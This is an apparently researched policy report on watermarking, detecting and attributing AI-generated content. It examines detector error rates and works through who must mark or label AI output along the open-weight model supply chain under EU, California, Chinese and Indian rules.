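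A detector with a low error rate can still wrongly flag many people's work. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023 after calculating that a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before. OpenAI had withdrawn its own text classifier a month earlier. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier recognised only 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text.

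### Checking a provider's own records

A company that runs a model can store the model's output and later check whether a piece of content matches it. This works equally well for old and new models, without changing the model or the content. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest storing text directly and using fingerprints for pictures and sound.

One simple image fingerprint works like this:

1. The software shrinks the picture to a greyscale grid, nine pixels wide and eight high.
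2. It compares each pixel with its right-hand neighbour and writes 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if not. This gives 64 bits.
3. To check another picture, it computes that picture's bits and counts the differences.

Compression should change only a few bits, while an unrelated picture should differ in about 32. If the company accepts up to ten differences and the bits behave like coin tosses, an unrelated picture has about a one in 100 million chance of matching a particular record. A company with ten billion records would then get around 100 accidental matches for every picture it checked, so large services need longer fingerprints or a second check.

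Paraphrasing a text often removes a watermark in its choice of words, but matching the text against stored AI outputs can still work. In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (2023), Krishna and colleagues searched a database of 15 million AI-written passages for ones with a similar meaning. They recognised 80% to 97% of paraphrased passages while wrongly flagging 1% of human writing.

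None of this helps when people run the weights themselves, because their output never passes through the developer's servers and the developer has nothing to store. Rerunning the model with the same request doesn't recreate the record either, because random choices during generation normally lead to a different picture or text.

Keeping records also affects every user's privacy. A stored answer may reveal an illness or a legal problem even if the question isn't stored. The Code therefore limits logging to output and gives users control over what the provider keeps and for how long. These safeguards also limit detection. If a provider deletes its records after 30 days, it can't use them to recognise a fake that appears six months later, and a user who plans to deceive people could presumably turn logging off.

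Companies may not keep full control of the records either. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted it as evidence in a copyright case. Storing only fingerprints would reduce this risk but leave the company with less evidence if someone disputed a match.

### Tracing content to a particular model

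Investigators sometimes want to know which model made something, as well as whether AI made it. They can use the decoders of Stable Diffusion and similar models as a clue because these networks, which turn a compressed description into pixels, are public.

In *AEROBLADE*, published in 2024, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer compressed a picture with an image generator's encoder, rebuilt it with the generator's decoder and measured how much the picture had changed. A picture that came from that decoder changes very little, because the decoder can produce it almost exactly, while a photograph usually changes more. The method needs no training examples and achieved an average precision of 0.992 across several generators, where 1 is perfect.

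An investigator could repeat the test with several public decoders and see which leaves the smallest difference. This might identify a family of models, but not the exact model. Most versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 made by hobbyists kept its decoder, so the test may show that their pictures are AI-generated without showing which version made them.

Trained classifiers can identify the source of content very accurately when there are few candidate models. Yu, Davis and Fritz showed in 2019 that a classifier could assign pictures to one of four older image generators, or to none of them, with about 99% accuracy. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of four open text models had written an answer, and it was right 96% of the time. When the four candidates were different sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to about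 60%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Such a classifier can only attribute content to the models it was trained to recognize. If the real source isn't one of them, it may attribute the content to the wrong model with high confidence. It also can't identify the person who ran the model, which is usually what an investigator most needs to know when an open-weight model has been downloaded millions of times.

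### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Someone runs it on a million items, of which AI made 5,000 (0.5%). It flags 4,500 of those, along with 9,950 of the 995,000 items that AI didn't make. Only 31% of its 14,450 flags are therefore correct.

The detector performs much better if AI made 5% of the items, although its error rates are the same:

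| | 0.5% made by AI | 5% made by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made items | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct flags | 4,500 | 45,000 |
| Wrong flags | 9,950 | 9,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 83% |

In general, the share of correct flags is:

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If 0.5% of content is AI-generated, this detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, or one mistake in every 2,000 genuine items, for 90% of its flags to be right.

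The same arithmetic applies to published test results. In tests by Chandra and colleagues, the best commercial image tool was right about 99% of the images it flagged, but roughly 63% of the images in that collection were fake. The tool caught 71% of the fakes, so its false positive rate was probably around 1%. At those rates, only about a quarter of its flags would be right in a collection with 0.5% fakes.

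A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. With the same error rates and independent errors, it would confirm 4,050 of the correct flags in the first example and only about 100 of the wrong ones. But real detectors often learn from similar data, so both may well misclassify the same blurry photograph.

These errors are acceptable for some uses. An AI developer who wants to keep generated pictures out of its training data would lose only 1% of the genuine ones. A fact-checking team would have 14,450 items to examine instead of a million, and those would include most of the fakes. But a university shouldn't punish a student because of a flag alone, and in the first example, a platform that removed every flagged video would delete more genuine videos than fakes.

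Researchers can also estimate how much AI content a collection contains without knowing which flags are right. They subtract the false positive rate from the share of items flagged, then divide by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the first example, the detector flags 1.445% of the items, and (1.445 − 1) / (90 − 1) gives the correct answer of 0.5%. The estimate depends on accurate measurements of the error rates. If the false positive rate were 1.2% but researchers still used 1% in the calculation, they would get about 0.7%.

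## Who is legally responsible at each link of the chain?

In the EU, the duty to mark usually starts with the first company that turns a model into a usable product and offers it under its own name. Anyone who builds a distinct product on top of it has a separate duty. A developer who published only the weights generally has none. If a private person runs those weights at home, perhaps nobody has to mark the output. California, China and India also impose duties on licensees, model hubs, app stores or social networks.

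Suppose a developer released an open-weight image model in 2024. A hobbyist fine-tuned it for portraits and posted the new weights on a model hub. An inference company runs the portrait version on its servers and sells access through an API, and an app maker uses that API in a branded picture app. An advertising agency uses the app to make a realistic picture of a cyclist on a bicycle company's new bike, then posts it on a social network with neither a mark nor a label.

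### The developer and the hobbyist

Most of the AI Act does not apply to systems released under free and open-source licences, but Article 50 does. In paragraph 23 of its guidelines, the European Commission confirms that whoever provides an open-source generator has the same marking duty as a company that charges for one. According to paragraph 24, however, people who publish free models, data or tools for others to build into a system have no duty under Article 50, as long as what they publish isn't itself an AI system.

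A developer that published only a file of weights doesn't have to mark anything. Paragraph 27 encourages model developers to build marking in anyway, because this helps downstream companies comply, but there is no penalty for declining. The Commission adds that marking may form part of the safety measures the Act requires for the most capable general-purpose models. An image model from 2024 is very unlikely to be in that group.

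The hobbyist's position is less obvious, but the rule for components should apply here too, because the hobbyist modified a model and published weights. Paragraph 11 addresses a different case, in which a company modifies an existing generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider of the new system, and the original provider remains responsible for the original one.

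That would change if the hobbyist put a working portrait generator online. The Act's exemption for personal, non-professional activity wouldn't help, because it covers only the duties of deployers. In the European Commission's example of a deepfake on a family Christmas card, the person who makes the card doesn't have to label the picture, but the provider of the generator still has to mark it.

A hobbyist with a free website could reasonably argue that they aren't a provider, because the Act defines placing a system on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. But it would be unwise to depend on this argument, because a person can also become a provider by putting a system into service, and the definition of that term doesn't mention commercial activity.

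### The hub

A hub that only stores a model's weights doesn't generate pictures or offer a generator under its own name, so it is probably neither a provider nor a deployer. Under paragraph 16 of the guidelines, hosting services that merely pass on AI content made by others are neither. That paragraph covers pictures and text rather than models, but the same reasoning should apply to a hub.

Rijsbosch and colleagues found interactive pages on Hugging Face that combined the hub's interface with somebody else's model. These pages are harder to classify. Under the Act's definition, who counts as the provider seems to depend on who developed the combined product and under whose name visitors use it. If the page presents the generator as the hobbyist's own app, that is evidence that the hobbyist is the provider. If the hub adds the same interface to thousands of models by default, it also has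 much of the responsibility for the working product. The guidelines do not settle the question.

### The inference company

The inference company is the first actor in the example with a clear duty to mark. It took a bare model, added the software that accepts a request and returns a picture, and now sells the result under its own name. The model's age and the developer's lack of a duty do not affect the company's duty.

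The company might argue that it sells only computing power. That would be a good defence for a firm that rents out an empty server, because the customer chooses the model and builds the system. It is much weaker for a company that lists the portrait model in its catalogue and returns finished pictures.

Moving abroad wouldn't remove the duty either, because a provider outside the EU is covered if people use its system's output in the EU. The European Commission says in paragraph 10 that if nobody has offered a system in the EU, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use there should not be enough by itself to bring the provider under the duty. A Canadian host that doesn't serve European customers could rely on this exception if one of its pictures turned up on a German website, although authorities could still treat the picture as non-compliant.

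### When is an app a system of its own?

Whether the app maker has to mark pictures depends on how much it has built. In Conventus Law's analysis, Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird describes two extremes.

The first is a thin interface. A company passes its users' requests to a chatbot or an API that already returns finished output, then passes the answers back. According to Belitz, this company has not developed a new AI system, because an interface doesn't infer anything. The company is a deployer, and the duty to mark stays with the provider of the underlying system.

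At the other extreme, a company builds a workflow that has its own purpose. The software plans several steps, searches internal documents, applies safeguards and calls a language model. This looks like a distinct system, so the company is its provider, even if only its own staff use it. Both companies may call the same API, so API use alone doesn't determine whether a company is a provider.

If the picture app is only a text box and a logo, its maker has a good argument that the inference company alone must mark the pictures. The maker has probably developed a system if the app also rewrites each request, chooses between several models, places the product in the scene and adds the advertising text. Most real apps fall somewhere in between, and Belitz warns that a company can become a provider even if it builds fairly little on top of a model.

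The thin-interface test is a lawyer's reading, and regulators may be stricter. In one of the European Commission's examples, a company that offers an image generator under its own name or trademark is a provider. A regulator could apply this to any branded app, especially since customers may not know whose system is behind it.

However, Article 3(3) of the Act also requires the company to have developed the system or had it developed. For high-risk systems, Article 25 expressly makes a company the provider if it puts its name on somebody else's product. The Act would have little need for that rule if adding a name were always enough to make a company the provider. Belitz notes that the rule doesn't apply to ordinary generators, which supports his reading.

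Whether an app's maker is legally required to mark content matters little for image apps, because the maker can easily mark the finished files anyway. It matters more for text apps, whose makers often have no good way to add a mark themselves.

Belitz points out that a company that substantially fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model, with documentation duties under another part of the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidance uses a rough threshold of one third of the original training compute. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model for portraits on a home computer would use far less than that.

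### Relying on somebody else's mark

More than one company in the chain can be responsible for marking the same picture, but they don't each have to add a mark. Paragraph 74 allows the provider of a system to rely on marking by the model's developer or by a specialist firm, if that marking meets the Act's requirements. The provider remains responsible for showing that it does.

If the company hosting the model watermarks every picture, an app maker with its own system can use that watermark to meet its marking duty. But if the host switches the watermark off in an update, the app maker will be in breach as well. A contract could let the app maker recover its losses from the host, but a regulator could still fine the app maker. An app maker that sends people to the host's detector must also make sure the tool works and gives results they can understand.

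Belitz sets out three ways for a company in this position to comply, and none of them guarantees that a regulator will be satisfied.

A company can rely on its supplier's marks if they are good enough. It should read the documentation, get contractual promises and a right to verify them, and test the marks itself. The app maker in the example could run a batch of pictures through the detector after the app has resized and compressed them, and repeat the test whenever the host changes the model.

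If the supplier doesn't mark its output, the company can sign and watermark the finished files itself. This is probably the safest choice for the picture app, since its maker controls every file it delivers.

The remaining route, for output that neither method covers (mainly free-form text), is for the company to do as much as is feasible and document why it can't do more. It could sign files in any format that holds metadata, keep a searchable record of outputs or their fingerprints, and offer a detector based on that record. Belitz recommends a dated file that explains where the system's design prevents marking. This file has to explain why the company didn't mark finished text, since the Commission recognises marking after generation as a possible technique. The company should revisit the explanation as the tools improve.

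The third route depends heavily on what suppliers offer. For example, a company using a Claude model that Anthropic now watermarks through its API would find it hard to argue that no suitable text mark was available.

### The agency, its client and the social network

The agency is a deployer because it decides whether and how to use the app. It doesn't need technical control over the app. Its duty is to label deepfakes, and the picture of the bicycle may well be one. The European Commission counts AI-generated product images as deepfakes if they could mislead people about how the real product looks. A photograph of the actual bicycle in front of an AI-generated street would usually not count.

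The agency is responsible for the label even if the app failed to add a mark. But Article 50 doesn't require deployers to check whether their tools mark the output, so the missing mark isn't the agency's breach.

The agency should also take proportionate steps to keep the label visible where people first see the advertisement. The European Commission suggests using contract terms with the partners that distribute the advertisement. The agency keeps the duty when it uses a freelancer who works on its behalf and under its control.

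The bicycle company is not a deployer if it only commissioned the advertisement and left the use of AI to the agency, but it might become one if it decided whether and how the agency should use AI.

Under paragraph 16, a social network that only carries the picture isn't a deployer either. The European Commission strongly encourages it to preserve marks and labels but can't fine it under Article 50 for removing them. Under paragraph 17, a company doesn't become a deployer by labelling other people's content, which removes one possible reason for a platform not to label it.

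The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. Article 35 lists prominent markings on realistic fakes, whether made with AI or other tools, among the possible measures, but doesn't require every platform to use them in every case. A platform with its own image generator can also be a provider, in which case it must mark the images that generator produces.

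In the example, a regulator could therefore pursue the inference company for the unmarked picture, and also the app maker if its app is a distinct system. If the picture is a deepfake, the regulator could pursue the agency for the missing label. It would have no case under Article 50 against the developer, the hobbyist, a hub that only stored the weights, the client or the network.

### When nobody has to mark the picture

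Suppose a man downloads the same portrait weights and runs them on his own graphics card. He makes a realistic picture of his town's mayor accepting a bribe and posts it on the social network from his personal account.

Nobody in this chain had to mark or label the picture under Article 50. The developer and the hobbyist published only components, the hub stored them, and no company turned the weights into a service. The man isn't a deployer because, according to the European Commission, the exemption for private use covers deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media. The network only carries the picture.

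A strict reader could argue that the man is a provider. The Act allows individuals to be providers, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. He combined model weights with other software and began using the result. The exemption for private activity covers only deployers, so it wouldn't protect him.

But a provider must also put the system into service under its own name or trademark, and a person who starts a downloaded program at home hardly does that. The European Commission's example of own use is an organisation that builds a chatbot in-house. It is also unlikely that legislators who exempted private users from labelling wanted them to install watermarking software.

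If the man regularly earned money from such pictures, he would be a deployer and would have to label his deepfakes. The picture of the mayor could also be unlawful under other rules, such as defamation law, but those rules don't require a machine-readable mark in the file.

### Weights published with ready-to-run code

The gap is widest if every open release counts as a component. Many releases include enough software to generate images straight away. CompVis, for example, published a sample script with Stable Diffusion.

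Model weights packaged with a command-line script can reasonably be called an AI system. The Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer from an input how to generate outputs, and the weights and script together can do that. The command line is also a simple user interface, a component that can turn a model into a system.

The publisher could answer that the script is sample code that shows other developers how to build the model into their own products. Users also have to install supporting software and find a suitable computer. Paragraph 24 specifically covers models and tools meant for customisation and integration.

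A few lines of example code on a model's page probably don't count as a system, but an installer that opens a window with a "generate" button probably does. The CompVis script could be classified either way.

The European Commission exempts components only if they do not constitute an AI system "in part or in whole", a phrase that adds to the confusion. If being part of a system were enough to lose the exemption, no model could qualify, because every model becomes part of a system when somebody uses it. The phrase presumably refers to packages in which one portion already works as a complete generator.

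Publishers can also split a release, with one group offering the model weights and another offering the program that runs them. Each can say that it published only a component and that the user completed the system. This argument is harder to make for a program that automatically downloads a model when the user first starts it, because its publisher is in effect offering a working generator, even though somebody else trained and hosts the model.

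A publisher worried about the marking duty could delete the sample script and keep offering the weights. Deleting the script would remove the publisher's duty without changing what the model can produce, and experienced users would soon find another program. The deletion could also make marking less common, since a script is a convenient place for a watermarking step that runs by default.

### What if the publisher can't reach the copies?

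If the developer did release a complete desktop generator in 2024, it was the provider of an existing system and had to take the "necessary steps" to comply by the December deadline. It can replace the version on its website with one that marks pictures, send an update to programs that accept updates, and offer a detector. It can also tell known users about the new version, but it can't make anyone install it.

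A strict reading of the guidelines could leave the developer in breach for as long as anyone uses an old copy. Paragraph 11 requires effective information throughout the life of the system as the provider placed it on the market. But under paragraph 81, what is feasible in the system's actual operating environment also matters. The developer cannot reach a copy on a disconnected computer, even though marking its pictures would be technically easy for the owner.

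The more sensible reading is that the developer must fix everything it still controls and make a serious effort to reach existing users. On this reading, it could not leave the unmarked program on its download page, because it controls each new download. Withdrawing the program to avoid the cost of an update might not be enough either, because existing users would then have no marked version to install. Neither the Act nor the guidelines deals directly with withdrawal.

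The EU's general market surveillance rules let authorities order companies to withdraw or recall products. Recalling a downloaded program would in practice mean asking people to delete it.

If the developer has closed, there may be no provider left to act. A company that bought the business might inherit some of its liabilities, depending on national law and the terms of the sale. People with old copies of the model can keep using them. An agency that does so would still have to label its deepfakes, but it would have no general duty to add the missing marks.

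Someone who revives an abandoned product can become responsible for it. A company that modifies the program and offers it under a new name becomes the provider of the new system and gets no extra time to comply. Volunteers who take over an open-source project could be in the same position. They may know how to fix bugs in an image program but have no experience running a public detector.

### California's rules for licensees

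California changed its marking law less than two months after the law took effect. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026, removed the threshold of a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The law now covers anyone who creates, codes or otherwise produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in the state. CalMatters records that the legislature passed SB 1000 as an urgency statute, so it applied immediately.

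The State of California's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally required a provider that licensed its system to another company to bind that company by contract to keep the system's ability to add hidden disclosures. A provider that learned the licensee had removed this ability had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system.

SB 1000 replaced revocation with a longer process, which Morrison Foerster describes as follows:

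1. The provider tells the licensee about its legal obligations when it grants the licence.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and offering it, including any copies. It must report to the provider what it has done.
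4. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it did neither, the provider must inform California's Attorney General.

Requiring developers to send a notice suits open-weight models better than compulsory revocation did. Some open licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable as long as users follow their terms. Black Forest Labs released its image model FLUX.1 [schnell] under Apache 2.0 in 2024. A developer that has used such a licence might have no right to revoke it, but can still send a notice.

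Providers don't have to monitor licensees for violations, and their responsibility for licensees extends only to identifiable ones. Both limits are in the final law and were already in the June draft, according to *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer may learn that a well-known inference company has disabled its marks, but it will rarely know who downloaded the weights anonymously.

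Older models pose a bigger difficulty. The process starts when a licensee modifies a system so that it stops complying. If the 2024 model never added marks, a company that runs it unchanged hasn't removed anything. The rule can preserve marks that the developer supplied, but it can't add them to old copies that lack them.

### California's rule for model hubs

From 1 January 2027, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) will prohibit hosting platforms from knowingly offering a generative system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output. A hosting platform is a website or app that offers the source code or weights of such a system for download. The rule makes no exception for older models.

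California therefore doesn't separate models from systems as sharply as the EU does. A developer who published only weights could be a covered provider in California, and so could the hobbyist, now that the law no longer requires a million users. But the law defines a generative system simply as an AI that can generate synthetic content, and AB 853 refers only loosely to the weights "of" such a system, so a court might still decide that a weights file alone doesn't qualify.

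It is also unclear what a hub would have to remove. The hidden disclosure must convey, among other things, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. Model weights alone can't do this. Even a watermark trained into the weights, such as Stable Signature, puts the same code in every picture, so it can't record the time of creation.

If hubs had to remove every set of weights that can't meet these requirements without additional software, nearly all open image models would come down. A narrower reading would cover only packages that include the software for making pictures but omit the disclosure. The law requires disclosures only as far as they are technically feasible, which favours the narrower reading. But that reading would let old weights stay online if they were released without the image-making software.

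The word "knowingly" limits the rule further. A hub with hundreds of thousands of models may not know what each one does, although a complaint about a particular model would make it harder to claim ignorance. The penalty clause in AB 853 that counts each day as a new violation names providers, large platforms and camera makers, but not hosting platforms.

### California's rule for social networks

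California will also require large platforms to do what the EU only encourages. The 2025 text of AB 853 applies to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million unique monthly users. From January 2027, they must check content for provenance data, tell users when the data reliably shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. They must not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible.

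These duties cover only data that follows a widely adopted standard. A platform would probably have to read Content Credentials but could ignore one company's private watermark. Under the original law, a provider could have complied by using a mark that no platform had to read. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Senator Josh Becker gave this mismatch as a reason for SB 1000, which now requires hidden disclosures to follow or work with recognised industry standards.

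In the example, the social network would have to preserve and show Content Credentials that the inference company attached. But it would find nothing in the picture of the mayor, and AB 853 doesn't require it to look for unmarked AI content.

### China and India check at publication

China does require platforms to go further. Article 6 of its labelling measures sets out three levels of certainty for services that distribute content:

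- If the file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform adds a visible notice saying so.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made the content, the notice says that it may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it can treat the content as suspected AI material and label it accordingly.

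The platform must also record its own name or code and a reference number in the metadata. Users must declare AI content when they publish it, and Article 10 prohibits anyone from maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding the labels.

Article 7 requires app stores, when they review an app, to ask whether it generates content with AI and, if so, to check its labelling materials. This check would give the app maker in the worked chain a reason to ask the inference company about marks before launch. The EU's Article 50 places no such duty on app stores.

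Under the Chinese measures, the man who made the picture of the mayor would have to declare that AI made it when he uploaded it. The platform might add a warning even if he didn't. Nobody would have to change the copy of the model he used. The measures have no special rule for sites that only host weights, so China relies less on controlling downloads than California may from January.

India's February 2026 amendments divide duties between tool providers and platforms. Intermediaries whose tools create content must label it and embed metadata, and must not let users remove either. These duties could apply to both the inference company and the app maker, depending on how they operate.

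Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether their content is synthetic before publishing it. They must use appropriate technical measures to verify the answer, and label the content if either the answer or the check shows that it is synthetic. Platforms that knowingly allow unlabelled synthetic content risk losing their legal protection.

For output from an old, unmarked model, the Indian check depends on an honest user or a forensic detector. A platform will miss most deliberate fakes if it trusts users, and will label genuine videos as synthetic if it trusts its detector too much. China's "suspected" category lets a platform show that it is unsure, though viewers may not pay much attention to the difference.

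### Duties along the chain

The table shows each actor's likely legal position. Duties outside the EU apply only if the relevant law covers both the actor and its service.

| Actor | Position under Article 50 in the EU | Main duties elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of bare weights | No duty; the Commission encourages marking | California may treat it as a provider, which must add disclosures and inform licensees |
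| Hobbyist who posts fine-tuned weights | No duty, unless they also offer a working generator | California may treat them as a provider |
| Model hub | Probably no duty for storing weights; unclear for interactive model pages | California: from 2027, must not knowingly offer systems that lack disclosures |
| Inference company | Provider; must mark pictures and make a detector available | California: as a licensee, must fix or stop using a system it made non-compliant within 96 hours of a notice. China and India: must label output |
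| App maker with a distinct system | Provider; may rely on the host's mark but remains responsible | China: must tell app stores whether the app generates content. India: must label output |
| App maker with a thin interface | Probably a deployer, with no duty to mark | May still have the same duties in China and India |
| App store | No duty | China: must ask about AI features and check labelling materials |
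| Advertising agency | Deployer; must label deepfakes | China and India: must declare AI content when posting it on covered platforms |
| Agency's client | No duty if it leaves the use of AI to the agency | Must declare AI content in China and India if it posts the picture itself |
| Social network | No duty for content it only carries; very large platforms must manage risks under the Digital Services Act | California: from 2027, must preserve and show standard provenance data. China and India: must check and label content |
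| Private person running the model at home | Most likely no duty | China and India: must declare AI content when posting it on covered platforms |

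## Where should the duty fall when the original developer cannot act?

The marking duty should fall mainly on the company that runs a model for other people, since that company handles every output and a regulator can usually find it. Developers can help with models they haven't released yet, model hubs can steer new users towards marked versions, and social networks can keep and display the marks that others add. None of them can make a private person mark the output of an old copy. Laws on fraud, impersonation and abuse are probably more useful than another marking rule for dealing with harm done with such copies.

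Where the duty should fall is contested. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counts deciding who is responsible among the most significant challenges in applying the EU rules. The experts who wrote the Code of Practice changed their answer in less than three months.

### How the EU dropped its rule for open weights

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, appeared on 17 December 2025. It proposed that every signatory releasing an open-weight model train a mark into the weights. A separate measure would have required signatories supplying generative models of any kind, open or closed, to build in marking and provide a detector before putting a model on the market.

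The aim was to make compliance easier for companies further down the chain. Bontcheva and colleagues recommended that these companies, including small ones, keep costs down by choosing models that already marked their output. They also acknowledged that the security of a mark built into a model is "inherently limited", because anyone who downloads the model also receives the mark's secret key, at least implicitly.

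The second version followed in early March 2026, after written feedback from hundreds of participants and a round of meetings in January. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, dropped the open-weight measure and only encouraged model developers to add marks. They explained that they had turned the parts of the first draft that went beyond the AI Act into voluntary measures. Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, likewise notes that the change fits the Act, because Article 50 places duties only on systems.

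According to WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, open-source developers had objected mainly that marking weights was technically difficult and that the marks had limited value. WITNESS accepted these concerns as legitimate but wanted the drafters to restore the measure and address them in guidance.

The reason for the change affects whether the measure could return. Better watermarks might solve a feasibility problem, but if the measure was outside the Act's legal scope, legislators would probably have to amend the Act. The drafters cited only legal scope, though WITNESS believes the measure was within it.

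Although signatories to a voluntary code could in principle promise more than the law requires, Bontcheva and colleagues define the mandatory measures in the final version of the Code as those a signatory must meet to comply with Article 50. Including marks in model weights among these measures would have implied that model developers already had a legal duty to add them.

The final Code of June 2026 kept model-level marking voluntary. It also relaxed a condition in the second draft that let a company rely on a supplier's mark only if the supplier had signed the Code and shown the authorities that its method complied. Companies now have a wider choice of suppliers but are responsible for more of the checking.

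WITNESS still lists open-weight models among the Code's main gaps. The European Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the question could come up again by 2028.

### Developers could mark once for everyone

If 500 companies build products on the same model, a mark in the weights could spare many of them from developing their own marks. It would also cover people who run the model at home, whom Article 50 leaves out. WITNESS stresses this second point because it believes this group includes many people who deliberately spread disinformation.

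WITNESS proposed sharing the work. The original developer would add a mark during training, people who fine-tune the model would preserve it where technically feasible, and hubs would make sure the models they distribute keep their mark or are given one.

Marks in weights often fade when people fine-tune or merge models, and new marks don't reach copies people have already downloaded. A rule for developers would also be hard to enforce. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that under the AI Act's existing open-source rules, developers declare their own compliance, regulators can't verify it, and developers based abroad face no meaningful consequences. If only European developers marked their weights, users could download a foreign model instead.

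WITNESS replies that "imperfect friction is still friction", and that weak marks are a reason to invest in better ones. This is a persuasive argument about casual users, most of whom will never modify a model or look for an unmarked one. It is much weaker for the disinformation campaigns that worry WITNESS most, because the people running them have the strongest reason to keep using an old copy.

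A duty for new releases still seems worthwhile if developers can add marks cheaply without making the model worse. Lawmakers could limit it to companies that release large models commercially, which would spare hobbyists and university groups. The duty would reduce openness only modestly, although researchers who need an unmarked model for comparison would want an exception.

### App makers and hosts control what users receive

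A company that runs a model for customers can mark the model's output even if the model is old and its developer no longer exists. The company also earns money from the service, so it is reasonable to expect it to pay for marking. The audit of 50 image generators described earlier found marks in only 38% of them before the duty applied, so many companies evidently needed a legal reason to act.

The companies object to the cost. Clifford Chance's *Making AI Transparency Work* (2026) reports on an Amazon-supported industry discussion of the second draft. Participants included Black Forest Labs and three sellers of video or photo tools, Colossyan, Photoroom and Synthesia. They said that many products combine models from several suppliers and that the seller has little control over how each model marks its output.

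Participants also raised the running cost of video watermarks, some of which increase the bandwidth needed to deliver a video by about 20%. If a small company pays €5,000 a month for delivery and the price rises in proportion, the watermark adds €1,000 a month. A company that sells worldwide may also have to build some features only for Europe. Participants knew of no other major jurisdiction that required watermarks in ordinary text or two layers of marking.

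These companies have an interest in emphasising the costs because they would bear them, but the problem of control is real. Clifford Chance wanted the Code to present watermarking as one voluntary option among several, or at least to exempt all free-form text. The drafters kept both requirements, except for very short text. Companies that use the models therefore have a firm duty that the model developers do not, and they have to buy or build a marking method themselves if their supplier adds no mark.

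The Code lets small companies share a detector or use a supplier's. If a signatory has fewer than a million monthly users and its detector is expensive to run, it may charge most people who send unusually many requests.

The European Commission reports that about half of the Code's signatories are small and recent companies, which suggests that many small firms consider the work affordable. The figure doesn't show what marking costs a typical small company, because firms that found it too expensive probably would not have signed.

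Developers who don't build marking into a model's weights could still reduce these costs by supplying a tested marking step and a detector with the model, and documenting how well both work. A small app maker would then have to install and check a method instead of designing one. The final Code encourages this, and lawmakers could reasonably make it a condition of selling a model to businesses.

### Hubs could refuse unmarked models

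A hub that hosts models for download can act even when the original developer has shut down. It could stop distributing a 2022 model that doesn't mark its output, though it can't change the copies people already have. A few large hubs handle much of this distribution, and regulators could supervise them more easily than thousands of individual uploaders.

A strict rule would be difficult to carry out. To find out whether a model marks its output, the hub would have to run the model and check the results with a detector for every kind of mark. It would have to repeat the test for each modified version. Most old models would fail because they never had a mark.

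Removing all unmarked models would also hurt people who use them for good reasons. Researchers need old models to repeat earlier experiments, and developers of forensic detectors train them on the models' output. Hobbyists would lose models they had shared legally, and often could not afford to make marked replacements. Large hubs could probably afford the testing, but small ones might have to close.

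A model removed from one hub can still be available elsewhere. In May 2025, Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models made to imitate real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. A hub can therefore act against a well-defined category of models, but a rule needs to cover several hubs to have much effect.

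Supporters of a duty for hubs could answer that making a model harder to find still reduces its use, since many people take whatever appears first. That argument supports milder measures than a general ban. A hub could list marked versions first and show a warning beside unmarked ones. It could also mark everything visitors generate on its own pages, where it controls the software.

Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* already recommends a watermarking tool in Gradio, the company's software for building simple interfaces to models. Making such a tool the default on hosted pages would take far less work than testing every model, and researchers could still download unmarked weights.

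### Platforms see content from every model

Social networks see fakes from the widest range of sources. Whether a fake comes from a new commercial service or a four-year-old copy of a model on somebody's laptop, it usually has to pass through a platform to reach a large audience. The biggest platforms also have more money and engineers than most app makers.

EU law gives very large platforms a limited role. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that deployers can meet their own disclosure duty by using these platforms' labelling tools. A small advertising agency could therefore tick a box when uploading a deepfake instead of designing a label.

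Slaughter and May identifies a harder case, in which someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it widely. It is unclear whether the platform should be liable for carrying it or the provider for using a mark that failed. If platforms were liable for every unmarked fake, they would have to check everything people posted for signs of AI. Forensic detectors make enough mistakes that a platform might label many genuine videos as AI-generated, including evidence of real abuses.

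Such a duty could also threaten privacy and anonymous speech. Platforms might demand more information from people who post content without a recognised mark. If the duty covered private messages, platforms would have to examine them, which is hard to reconcile with end-to-end encryption.

Even a duty to preserve marks can expose people if the metadata contains personal details. WITNESS proposes requiring companies to keep information about the tools and edits, but to leave out information that could identify a person, an original file or sensitive circumstances unless the person concerned chooses to include it. The final Code goes part of the way by encouraging signatories to leave private details out of the metadata and to store separately any that are necessary or that the user requests.

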